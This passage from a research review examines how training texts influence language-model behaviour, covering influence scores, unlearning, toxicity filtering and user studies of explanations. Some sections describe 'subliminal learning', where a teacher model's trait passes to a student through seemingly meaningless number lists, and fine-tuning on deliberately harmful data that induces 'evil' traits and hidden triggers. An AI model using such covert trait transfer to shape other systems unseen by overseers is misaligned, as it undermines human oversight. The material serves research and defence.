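No reader could see these differences in one passage. Suppose Zipf's coefficient averages 1.00 for random passages and 0.97 for selected ones, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. With 2,000 passages in each group, the difference between the averages is more than nine times its standard error, so it is almost certainly real. But if someone draws one passage from each group, the selected passage will have the lower coefficient only about 58% of the time. Even a reader who could estimate the coefficient by eye would do little better than chance at telling the groups apart from a handful of passages.

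The search method also makes patterns harder to see. To save computation, Han and colleagues calculated one gradient for every four passages and gave all four the same score. A selected passage may therefore have contributed nothing and been included only because of the other three.

For the spam task, Han and colleagues print part of an article about a Samsung virtual-reality headset beside a random passage about refugees in Bangladesh. Neither has anything to do with spam, and few people would guess which one was selected. Han and colleagues point out that unusual tokens such as "VR" and "AMOLED" recur in the headset article, which might teach a model to copy from earlier text. They call such patterns "sparse, noisy, and hard to analyze through manual inspections".

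They also describe their analysis as mainly correlational. The passages as a set improved in-context learning, but a property they didn't measure could be responsible. They propose building training data with the properties they found and checking whether in-context learning improves, which would be a much better test.

### Pooling millions of scores

If individual documents are too noisy to interpret, researchers can average their influence scores within categories that people understand. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) did this in *Capability Provenance in Language Models* for OLMo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used TrackStar to score 5.68 million documents from the model's pretraining data. A classifier had sorted the documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 groups, most of which contributed 10,000 documents.

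Averaging reduces random error. If the error in one document's score has a standard deviation of 20 and the true effect is 1, the score is useless by itself, but the error in the average of 10,000 such scores has a standard deviation of only 0.2. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the documents in a group share, such as a bias towards texts of a certain length.

Matlin and colleagues scored the documents against four multiple-choice benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science. The other two test knowledge of the social sciences and STEM subjects, using questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions. Across the 576 groups, the average scores for ARC-Challenge and the two MMLU benchmarks had correlations with each other between 0.76 and 0.86. SocialIQA's average scores had a correlation of at most 0.22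 with any of the others.

Some results fit what people would expect. Documents about literature and social life had positive average scores for SocialIQA and negative ones for the other benchmarks, which depended more on technical documentation. Other results are harder to explain. The highest-scoring group for SocialIQA, 16 standard deviations above the average group, was customer-support text about literature, in which documents average 245 words and are full of "I" and "you". Creative writing scored close to neutral, though many people would have expected it to teach a model about human relationships. Matlin and colleagues report that half of SocialIQA's top 20 groups were conversational and the other half were long expository texts such as manuals.

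Grouping makes a pattern visible, but readers still have to decide what it means. The customer-support texts may matter because people in them explain what they want and how they feel, or the score could reflect forms of address that the texts share with the benchmark's questions.

### Making the model forget the documents

Matlin and colleagues tested their scores with machine unlearning, which is further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents and is meant to leave everything else it learned intact. Each training step combines two gradients, scaled to the same length. One lowers the loss on a varied sample of documents from other topics, and the other raises the loss on the documents to forget. Training stops when the model's loss on those documents is about as high as the original model's loss on shuffled versions of them.

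For each of the 24 topics and each benchmark, the researchers made the model unlearn the 200 documents with the highest influence scores. As a control, they made it unlearn random documents from the same topic. They ran each comparison with three random seeds, giving 72 comparisons per benchmark. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost after unlearning the influential documents than after unlearning the random ones.

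| Benchmark | Original accuracy | Median extra loss, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU, STEM | 59.7% | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 75.2% | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

For SocialIQA, the documents picked out by their scores clearly mattered more than their neighbours, although the effect was modest. The evidence was weak for STEM knowledge, and there was no reliable difference for social-science knowledge. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting the influential documents did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones.

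Published descriptions of the control differ. In the June 2026 version of the paper, the random sets are the same size as the influential ones. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), a web page that presents the study's data, gives the size of each random set as 1,000 documents. Forgetting more documents would presumably do more harm, so a larger control would make the SocialIQA result more impressive. But set size could also affect how long the unlearning runs, which would make the comparison harder to interpret.

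The comparison also doesn't test the map of 576 groups very directly. Both sets of documents in a pair come from the same topic, so a difference between them can't be due to the topic. It supports the ranking of documents within a topic, which uses the same document scores that Matlin and colleagues considered too noisy to read. The scores seem to be informative for 200 documents taken together, even if any single score is unreliable. Because the unlearning used the 24 topics and ignored formats, nobody tested whether customer-support text about literature has the special role that its score suggests.

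Other parts of the study compare topics, with mixed results. Unlearning random documents from the whole corpus damaged SocialIQA about as much as unlearning many of the single topics did. Matlin and colleagues measured how selective the damage was by dividing the damage to the intended benchmark by the average damage to the other three. For SocialIQA, this ratio was 8.6 with influential documents from the highest-scoring topic, 11.6 with random documents from that topic, and 14.4 with influential documents from any topic. Restricting the search to the highest-scoring topic therefore made the damage less selective. The restriction did help on SocialIQA when they chose the topic after trial runs of unlearning, but a reader with only the scores cannot do that.

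Like upweighting, unlearning changes a finished model, so it can't replace retraining the model without those documents. The August 2026 revision of the paper adds tests on two more open models. Its abstract reports that the selective damage occurred in both, but that the map of influential groups was specific to each corpus. We may therefore learn something about OLMo3 and its data from the influence of customer-support text about literature, but little about how language models in general learn social reasoning.

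### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In the examples so far, the influential text had meaningful content that could have taught the model something. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case in which the content seems to be irrelevant, and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
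2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

After training only on numbers, the student sometimes names cats far more often than before. If a search for the source of this preference returned lists such as "412, 533, 654", almost every reader would wrongly conclude that the search was broken.

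A theorem by Cloud and colleagues, summarised in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain this. If the student starts from the same parameters as the teacher did, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

In a simple example, a teacher and a student model each have two parameters, both starting at 0, and instructing the teacher to love cats has the same effect as moving its parameters to (2, 1). The first parameter alone determines how much a model likes cats, while the answer to a number prompt is the sum of both. The teacher therefore answers the number prompt with 3, and the student answers with 0. With a squared-error loss (half the square of the difference) and a learning rate of 0.1, one training step on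 the teacher's answer moves the student to (0.3, 0.3). The student's liking for cats rises from 0 to 0.3 because its answer to the number prompt also depends on the first parameter.

The theorem covers the parameters as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will pass to the student. If the answer to the number prompt were three times the second parameter minus the first, the teacher would answer 1 and the step would move the student to (−0.1, 0.3). The student would still be closer to the teacher overall, but it would like cats less than before.

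Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues studied it in models trained with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They found that the effect was strongest with a medium number of added parameters and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. The effect also depended on the prompt. In one experiment with Qwen, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same opening instruction as the training. The share was 19.9% with a different opening instruction and 12.9% with none.

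In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute the claim that LoRA is responsible, because they produced the effect while training all the parameters of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They also found that teacher and student don't need the same starting point, though sharing one helps a great deal in Pythia. When both came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different initial parameters and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 percentage points.

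### What carries the trait

Researchers have looked for the trace that the preference must leave in the numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises two proposals. One is that the trait depends on a few positions where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens, since ignoring these positions during training removes most of the effect. The other is that a model's parameters can link unrelated tokens, so making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. Neither pattern would mean anything to a person reading the lists.

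Tang and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that number frequencies alone carry the trait. They counted how often the teacher began its answers with each number, then replaced all the numbers in a new set of lists with random draws at those frequencies. These artificial lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in a set of small OLMo models. Earlier studies of larger models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so what carries the trait probably differs between models. Where frequencies do carry it, this resembles in-context learning, because the pattern exists across thousands of lists but not in any one of them.

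Egan and colleagues looked for the trait in the parameters instead. They fine-tuned copies of one model on datasets for different tasks, all written by the same teacher, and compared how the parameters changed. The teacher's trait should appear to a similar degree in every copy, unlike skills specific to one task. When they amplified the most consistent change, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other subjects. The method always finds some consistent change, even when there is no trait, so someone still has to examine how the model behaves. But it recovered a preference that reading the data would not have revealed, and nobody had to know in advance what to look for.

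### From fine-tuning to pretraining

These experiments involve fine-tuning or training one model to imitate another, so they don't show that a pretraining corpus passes on traits in this way. The student trains on a concentrated set of outputs from one teacher, while a pretraining corpus mixes text from many sources, much of it written by people. The theorem doesn't apply to human authors, who don't share a model's parameters.

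Tang and colleagues took their students from different stages of pretraining, which provides some indirect evidence about pretraining itself. In one version, students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token. A student from step 2,000 of Pythia's 143,000 pretraining steps acquired almost no preference, even from a teacher from a much later step. By step 4,000, students could acquire one. When students learned from lists of numbers instead, the effect stayed weak until much later in pretraining and then rose sharply. So a model apparently has to learn a good deal of ordinary language before unrelated text can change its preferences in this way. Model-written text that appears later in a corpus might have such an effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

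A text can change a model's behaviour without containing anything related to that behaviour, so a reader can't rule out a text's influence just because its content is unrelated. How often this happens in pretraining is unknown.

### When an example looks wrong

Readers' judgements are less informative for some behaviours than for others. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 candidate texts influenced a behaviour, but that the behaviour is something like in-context learning. Readers call only 30% of the influential texts sensible, along with 20% of the other 900. They reject 70 influential texts and 720 others, so a rejected text still has about a 9% chance of being influential, compared with 10% before anyone read it. A text they call sensible has only about a 14% chance. For this kind of behaviour, an implausible example is therefore very weak evidence against the method that found it.

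A strange result is not evidence for the method either. Someone who knows about subliminal learning could excuse any strange result, such as the podcast about comics that TrackStar returned for a fact about Cadillac, by saying that the connection must be hidden. The researchers who established hidden influence all made a comparison that could have contradicted their claim, and for Matlin and colleagues it sometimes did. Han and colleagues would have had no evidence of hidden influence if random passages had improved in-context learning just as much.

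## How choosing and reading a few examples can mislead

Influential text often has a pattern that a person could recognise, but a reader sees perhaps five texts out of millions. Someone chooses the output or task to be explained, a formula scores the training texts against it, and a rule uses the scores to pick a short list. Then a person reads the list and decides what the texts have in common. The list can look reasonable even if there was a mistake at any of these steps.

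### Incidental details of the query

Many influence methods use the loss on a single output as the query. That loss covers every token of the output, including many unrelated to the behaviour in question.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of neutral and extreme opinions. When they asked the model how to get revenge on someone, it recommended a weapon from the black market and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech laws. To see which training texts had influenced this answer, they sorted the texts into groups with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into separate features. Under ordinary influence functions, the most influential groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, so a reader of those texts would be unlikely to guess that the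 query was about violence.

For example, suppose one parameter controls malice and another controls legal-sounding prose. Ten tokens of the answer each have the gradient (1, 0), and ninety each have (0, 0.3), so the gradients sum to (10, 27) for the whole answer. The dot product with this sum is 10 for a malicious rant with the gradient (1, 0) and 27 for a tax guide with the gradient (0, 1). The tax guide ranks first because so much of the answer is legal-sounding prose.

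Kowal and colleagues replace the loss with a measurement inside the model. Earlier research had found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If **v** is one of these directions and **a**(*x*) is the model's activity at one layer for the output *x*, the influence of a training text *z* on the trait is

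I(*z*) = ∇(**v** · **a**(*x*))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Only the first gradient differs from the ordinary formula. For the revenge answer, the top groups now concerned slavery and race relations, conspiracy theories and criminality, and their influence came almost entirely from the malicious half of the training data. Kowal and colleagues report that the top group scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group under ordinary influence functions, but that ratio means little because their score measures changes in internal activity and the ordinary one measures changes in loss.

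Their retraining experiments are better evidence. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets of opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics. Half the examples in each dataset were deliberately bad. They ranked the examples by influence, retrained the models without the top-ranked examples or on only those examples, and had a language model rate the new models' answers for each trait from 0 to 100. On all four datasets, Concept Influence separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones better than ordinary influence functions. On insecure code, Qwen scored about 1 for "evil" after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times as much after training on a small influential subset.

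The two kinds of query also ranked the texts quite differently. On three of the four datasets, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.37 to 0.45, even though both used the same approximation of the Hessian. A reader could therefore see mostly different texts only because someone defined the query differently.

A concept query can also mislead because someone must choose the concept in advance. A search for texts connected with "evil" will tend to return texts that look evil, so the results seem plausible partly because of the concept chosen. Kowal and colleagues avoided this in a toy experiment with a 33-million-parameter model by comparing the model's features before and after fine-tuning. They found features that identified the texts responsible for a hidden trigger without knowing in advance what to look for.

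Concept Influence's advantage over ordinary influence functions was also less clear in some tests. When the researchers removed whole groups of texts, it identified more of the harmful ones only after about half the dataset was gone, so this result is weak evidence about the five top-ranked texts. On a collection of human-written conversations, the best method used no gradients and measured only how strongly each text activated the "evil" direction. Training on the 5% of the data that this method rated safest gave an "evil" score of 0.8, compared with about 2.3 for the full dataset, and did not reduce the model's ability to follow instructions.

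### Toxic text and the word "the"

All of those experiments used fine-tuning data. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, studied toxicity in pretraining data and found that a broad query does not guarantee useful scores. They trained Pythia-160M from scratch on a billion tokens of web text. To build the query, they took prompts and continuations from a toxicity benchmark, kept the continuations that a classifier rated as toxic, and averaged their gradients, which should make the query depend less on the incidental details of any one continuation. They then scored every training document with EK-FAC, deleted the documents with the highest scores, and retrained the model from scratch.

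Deleting up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting 50% reduced it by 33%, but the model became much less fluent. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by 21%, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 13%. Some of this damage probably came from training on half as much text.

A much simpler filter did better. Coalson and colleagues used clean text to replace every document that a toxicity classifier flagged, and average toxicity fell by 39% while the model stayed almost as fluent as before. They scored each prompt by the most toxic of 25 continuations. The comparison favours the classifier, because the researchers also used it to measure the result and because replacing documents kept the corpus at full size. Still, it shows that removing toxic documents could reduce toxicity substantially, so the influence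 scores had apparently failed to rank enough of them near the top.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish three things that those document scores had mixed together:

- **Common function words.** A toxic sentence is still an English sentence, full of commas and words like "the", so almost any English text helps a model to predict it.
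- **Isolated odd tokens.** A few tokens in a harmless document can have high scores for no apparent reason.
- **Toxic passages.** These are what a reader would expect to find.

Suppose documents A and B have 500 tokens each. A contains ten toxic tokens that score 0.5 each and 490 ordinary ones that score 0.01 each, for a total of 9.9. B contains no toxic tokens, but each of its tokens scores 0.02, for a total of 10. B ranks higher, and a reader of B will either reject the method or, worse, read something faintly unpleasant into the document.

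Coalson and colleagues changed the scoring to address each problem. They subtracted each text's influence on a set of non-toxic continuations, much as Sindlinger and colleagues did with correct and incorrect sentences. This should cancel the contribution of ordinary words. They also scored each token separately and kept only those in the top 1%. To avoid isolated odd tokens, they prioritized documents with many high-scoring tokens and a high total score across them. They included the tokens adjacent to each high-scoring one because toxicity usually extends over several words. They stopped once they had selected 2% of the corpus.

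Training then penalised the model for predicting the selected tokens. Average toxicity fell to between a quarter and a fifth of its original level, or slightly below, in the four models Coalson and colleagues trained this way. Fluency fell slightly for Pythia-160M but more for a billion-parameter Llama model, whose perplexity rose from 17.8 to 23.0. Because the final method also changed how the model trained on those tokens, we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from better scores. However, Coalson and colleagues report that simply taking the highest-scoring tokens was ineffective in preliminary tests, so the isolated odd tokens were probably a real problem.

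The deletions could also have failed because toxic language is spread thinly across the corpus, so that a model can learn it from whatever remains, even if every deleted document was influential. Coalson and colleagues give this as their reason for penalising toxic tokens instead of deleting them. A short list of toxic documents could then be faithful and still mislead a reader into thinking that removing those documents would solve the problem.

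### Outliers and near-copies

Even with accurate scores, someone has to decide which texts to show, and they usually show those with the highest scores. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) describes two problems with this rule. The top of the ranking tends to contain outliers that have a large effect on almost any output, like the unusual images that dominated the lists of Barshan and colleagues. It can also contain near-copies, so a reader may learn no more from five texts than from one.

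To compare selection rules without retraining, they propose a *selection relevance score*. It measures how well the gradients of the selected texts, taken together, can reproduce the gradient of the output they are meant to explain:

ξ = E‖**g**‖² / E‖**g** − A**t**‖²

Here **g** is the gradient of the output, A holds the gradients of the selected texts, and **t** is a list of weights, one per text. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so A**t** is a weighted average of the selected gradients. The double bars mean length, and E means the average over many outputs. Schoenegger and Roth report the score in decibels, as 10 log₁₀ ξ. At 10 dB, the squared error is a tenth of the squared length of **g**, and at 0 dB the selection approximates **g** no better than a vector of zeros would.

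Suppose **g** is (2, 2), which has a squared length of 8, and the selection has room for two texts.

| Selected texts | Gradients | Weighted average | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two near-copies | (4, 0) and (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 8 | 0 dB |
| Two different texts | (4, 0) and (0, 3) | (1.67, 1.75) | 0.17 | 17 dB |
| Two outliers | (20, 20) and (20, 20) | (20, 20) | 648 | −19 dB |
| Two texts with little effect | (0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) | (0.1, −0.1) | 8.02 | −0.01 dB |

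A second near-copy of a text adds nothing, but two different texts can together account for most of the gradient. The outliers score very badly even though their gradients point in exactly the right direction, because the weights must add up to 1 and so cannot scale those gradients down.

Schoenegger and Roth tested the selection rules on three small language models they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. For each of 1,000 outputs, they selected texts from a pool of about 86,600 fine-tuning examples. They ranked the pool with DataInf, which approximates influence functions, LESS, which compares gradients, and BM25. The table gives the average score for selections of ten texts. Removing the "most helpful" texts should raise the loss most, while the "most influential" texts have the largest scores in either direction.

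| Selection rule | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential (for BM25, most shared words) | −22.9 dB | −22.3 dB | 22.2 dB |
| Most helpful | −21.5 dB | −21.8 dB | – |
| Most influential, balanced with coverage | −20.3 dB | −20.2 dB | 30.0 dB |
| Random | −2.6 dB | −2.6 dB | −2.6 dB |
| Least influential | −0.1 dB | −0.1 dB | −1.0 dB |

With both gradient methods, the usual selection rules did far worse than choosing at random, and selecting the *least* influential texts did best. Schoenegger and Roth think this makes sense for explanations meant to support an output, because removing such texts is least likely to change it.

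The scores may instead reflect the lengths of the gradients. A score of −22 dB means that the squared error is about 160 times the squared length of **g**. A weighted average can miss by that much only if it is more than ten times as long as **g**, so the top-ranked texts must typically have had very long gradients. The least influential texts score close to 0 dB, like the pair of texts with almost no effect in the example above. They may do well only because their gradients are close to a list of zeros, which explains nothing. Schoenegger and Roth also tried other restrictions on the weights in preliminary experiments and saw no substantial change in the rankings, so length may not be the whole reason. These results are a reason to distrust the top of a gradient ranking, but they don't justify showing readers random texts, which also scored below 0 dB.

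Their remedy is to balance influence against coverage, which is how well the selected texts represent the 100 texts at the top of the ranking. It adds one text at a time, and each time picks the candidate with the highest value of

(gain + 1)^λ / cost^(1−λ)

The gain is how much adding the candidate improves coverage. The cost runs from 1 for the most influential of the 100 texts to 100 for the least, and λ sets the balance between gain and cost. Suppose λ is 0.5. A near-copy of a text already on the list, with a gain of 1 and a cost of 1, scores 1.41. A less influential text about something new, with a gain of 15 and a cost of 4, scores 2, so it is added instead. If λ were 0, only influence would count and the near-copy would be added.

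In a case that Schoenegger and Roth print, this remedy removed most of the repeated prompts from the list. It also improved the average scores, but even the best version for the two gradient methods reached only about −18 dB, far below random choice. This isn't very surprising, because the remedy can only choose from the top 100 texts, and if most of those are outliers, a more varied selection will still be mostly outliers.

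Schoenegger and Roth also checked whether a higher relevance score predicts a real effect. They trained each model for one step on the selected texts and measured whether this made the original output more likely than a step on random texts did. The correlation between this effect and the relevance score was only 0.09 across all selections, but 0.58 among those that scored above 0 dB, which they take as support for the score. Within this higher-scoring group, however, the correlation was about 0.5 for BM25, which chooses texts by shared words, and between −0.42 and −0.06 for the two gradient methods. The check therefore supports the score mainly for texts chosen by BM25.

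Schoenegger and Roth ran no user study. They say that relevance is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Their experiments used fine-tuning data, so the figures may not apply to pretraining corpora. Near-copies seem likely to be a problem there too, since web text contains many duplicates.

### Different methods, different explanations

Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve methods and found little agreement between methods of different kinds. The pattern was much the same across models, so it is unlikely to be chance. Someone who distrusts one method and tries a different kind will therefore probably see mostly different texts.

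Two methods could rank a whole corpus differently and still usually agree about which of two texts matters more. Schoenegger and Roth tested this by using one method's scores for a pair of texts to predict which text another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when one used word overlap and the other used external embeddings.

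Even when one method predicts another's choices well, the two may show a reader different texts. The test fits a separate prediction rule for each output, and the rule can reverse the order of the scores. Two methods that ranked the texts in opposite orders would therefore count as perfectly predictable from each other, although one would show the reader the texts that the other ranked last. Gradient similarity and influence functions, for instance, predicted each other's choices well, but their rankings were almost uncorrelated.

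To find the reasons for the disagreements, Schoenegger and Roth read the five most similar training examples that different methods returned for the same text. BM25 often matched the wording of prompt templates, such as an instruction to adopt a persona. Gradients and embeddings more often matched the form of the answer. They sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff, although the subjects are unrelated.

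A reader who wants to know why a model refused a request might conclude from the BM25 list that the model learned to refuse from prompts with a certain persona. From the gradient list, they might instead conclude that refusing is one of several stock responses the model has learned. Both explanations are readable, and nothing in the texts shows which is right. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report only the one that suits their claim. A researcher could easily do the same unintentionally by trying methods until one returns texts that make sense.

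### Seeing a pattern in a short list

A list can also mislead because of how people read it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) discovered this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* while trying to find out what individual neurons in BERT respond to. They used the common method of running many sentences through the model, finding the ones that activate a neuron most strongly, and looking for what those sentences share.

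The top sentences for neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each of three collections of text. In a collection of Quora questions, they were questions about the meaning of songs, and someone who read only those would probably conclude that the neuron detects song titles. In sentences from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Across four collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

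They also tested how easily people see patterns. Two annotators read each list of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen it. Some lists contained the top sentences for a neuron, one of the 768 numbers BERT uses to represent a sentence. Others contained the top sentences for a random direction, an arbitrary mixture of all 768 numbers. The rest contained random sentences.

| What the annotators read | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
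|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron (25 lists) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction (33 lists) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences (29 lists) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

For every list from a random direction, and for about half of the lists of random sentences, at least one annotator saw a pattern. The six annotators ranged from about 0.6 to 1.6 patterns per list on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that some of the patterns came from the annotators and not from the sentences.

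But many of the patterns were real. BERT represents similar sentences with similar numbers, so the sentences that lie furthest in any direction often come from one cluster and share a subject. The mistake is to treat that subject as the meaning of the direction. Outliers also contributed to the illusion, though it remained when they were removed. The most unusual 1% of the Quora questions made up 48% of the entries in the top-ten lists, and one question about a rap lyric appeared in 56 of the lists.

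People read data evidence in much the same way, by naming what the top few texts have in common. Kowal and colleagues warn that such readings vary between people, miss patterns and suffer from confirmation bias. Matlin and colleagues add that a readable label is only a hypothesis, because a text's structure, source or wording could each produce the same score. The choice of corpus also matters. If Han and Tsvetkov had searched only the Wikipedia part of BERT's pretraining data, they would have had different passages to describe and might have found an equally sensible theme.

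However, the analogy is imperfect, because a neuron's meaning is supposed to hold for any text, so conflicting patterns in different collections refute any simple account of it. Pretraining examples are evidence about one corpus, where a skill can have several sources, so a reader can find different sources in two samples and be right about both.

The illusion also depends on how BERT represents sentences, and gradients may not cluster by subject in the same way. Gradient searches often produce less tidy lists than those of Bolukbasi and colleagues, with oddities such as ORCA's stray punctuation marks. The illusion is probably a greater danger for searches that compare a model's internal representations, such as the ORCA study's search for embedding neighbours. To find out how large the danger is for gradient searches, researchers could run one with a random direction in place of the task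 gradient and ask people to interpret the results.

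## Testing the judgement of human readers and of language models

Many experiments have tested whether explanations help people understand a model, and some used training examples as the explanations. The models classified images, tables, recordings or short texts, so none of these experiments shows directly how well people interpret pretraining data. Researchers who work on pretraining data have mostly interpreted it themselves, as Han and Tsvetkov did, or relied on a single expert, as Liu and colleagues did for OLMoTrace.

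### What developers asked for

Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) asked people what they would want from training data attribution (*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*). They first interviewed ten people who used or built machine-learning systems, half of them in health care. None had heard of training data attribution. Those who only used finished systems were generally not very interested in the training data, while developers saw the data as the main thing they could change when a model went wrong.

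The researchers then surveyed 31 developers, who tried a mock debugging tool in two imaginary jobs, one on an app that identifies birds and one on credit scoring. The tool showed them a real model's mistake and training examples relevant to it. Developers could choose whether relevance meant the effect of removing an example, changing its label or giving it ten times the weight. They could also choose how the tool measured the model's behaviour and whether it showed one example or as many as ten. They submitted the settings they found most useful for understanding the mistake.

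Developers chose ten examples in 64% of the submissions, and nobody chose one or two. Ten was the maximum, so some might have wanted more. They said a group gave them a better overview and let them check a hypothesis, but should stay small enough to manage. They agreed on little else. Removing examples and giving them extra weight each got a little under 40% of the choices, and changing the label got 23%. No developer chose the combination that most research uses to define influence, which is the effect of removing a single example on the loss.

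This is useful for someone designing a tool, but it isn't evidence that developers interpret examples correctly, because Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether anyone's account of a mistake was right. The developers' choices often followed from a hypothesis they already had. For instance, some thought the training images were not diverse enough and proposed collecting more varied ones. Someone with that idea could find support for it in ten examples whatever the real cause was. Bolukbasi and colleagues also gave their annotators lists of ten, and the annotators saw patterns in every list from a random direction.

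### Liking an explanation

In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues collected 4,970 answers from 455 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each question showed an input, the model's prediction and two explanations, and the participant chose the better explanation. One of the six explanation methods showed the training examples whose activity inside the model was most similar to the input's. The other five marked the parts of the input that mattered most. The table shows how often people chose the training examples when they were an option.

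| Type of input | Training examples chosen |
|---|---|
| Images | 89.6% |
| Heart recordings | 84.8% |
| Spoken words | 70.9% |
| Short texts | 43.7% |

For texts, people preferred LIME, which marks individual words with their estimated effect and won 70.4% of its comparisons. Jeyakumar and colleagues note that the nearest training texts could seem unrelated to the input. People may therefore not favour examples from pretraining data, which is all text and often looks much less related to the input.

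Participants only had to say which explanation they preferred. Jeyakumar and colleagues describe how a highlighting method might mark the sky as the reason for classifying an image as an airplane, when a person would rather see the airplane marked. If the model did rely on the sky, people who rejected that explanation rejected the more faithful one.

Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a game in which a neural network guesses what someone is drawing. When the network failed, some users saw training drawings of the object they had meant to draw. These users felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Other users saw training drawings that resembled their own but showed different objects, which did not always improve their opinion of the system. Cai and colleagues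 suggest that these comparisons sometimes exposed the system's limitations and, if so, an explanation can lower people's opinion of a system because it is informative.

### Predicting what the model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's outputs. They gave 39 tests to 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 responses. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

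Hase and Bansal ran two kinds of test. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input and the model's output, then predicted its output for a version of the input with some words or values changed. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Hase and Bansal included as many wrong model predictions as right ones, so participants could not do well just by giving the correct label.

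Prototype is the closest of the five methods to data evidence. It explains a prediction by showing the most similar case from a small stored set, sometimes with a few important words or values. The next table compares participants' ratings of each method, from 1 to 7, with the change in their accuracy. The ± figures give 95% intervals.

| Method | Rating, reviews | Rating, income | Forward test, change in points | Counterfactual test, change in points |
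|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.8 | 5.4 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor (rules) | 3.9 | 5.0 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 4.5 | 4.2 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | 3.9 | 4.6 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| All four combined | 4.5 | 5.1 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Prototype produced the largest gain in the counterfactual test, where average accuracy without explanations was about 63%, but it produced no gain in the forward test. Hase and Bansal think its examples may help only when people can see them next to the input. The gain could also be due to chance, since it is the only clear result among ten comparisons. If no method had any effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one such result about 40% of the time.

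Prototype also had an advantage over data evidence, because the case shown to participants determined the model's output. The model classifies each input by finding the nearest stored case. Even so, Hase and Bansal are unsure why one of the cases printed in the paper was the most similar to the input.

Participants rated how well each explanation showed why the system reached its output, but these ratings were a poor guide to the accuracy of their predictions. On the income task, they gave Prototype the lowest rating of all. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction, so a modest link is still possible. Asking people whether an explanation is good does not seem to be a substitute for testing their predictions.

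Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, report a similar gap when 288 people decided on loan applications with an AI system's help. Participants found counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would reverse the prediction, less understandable than other kinds, but these explanations made their decisions more accurate.

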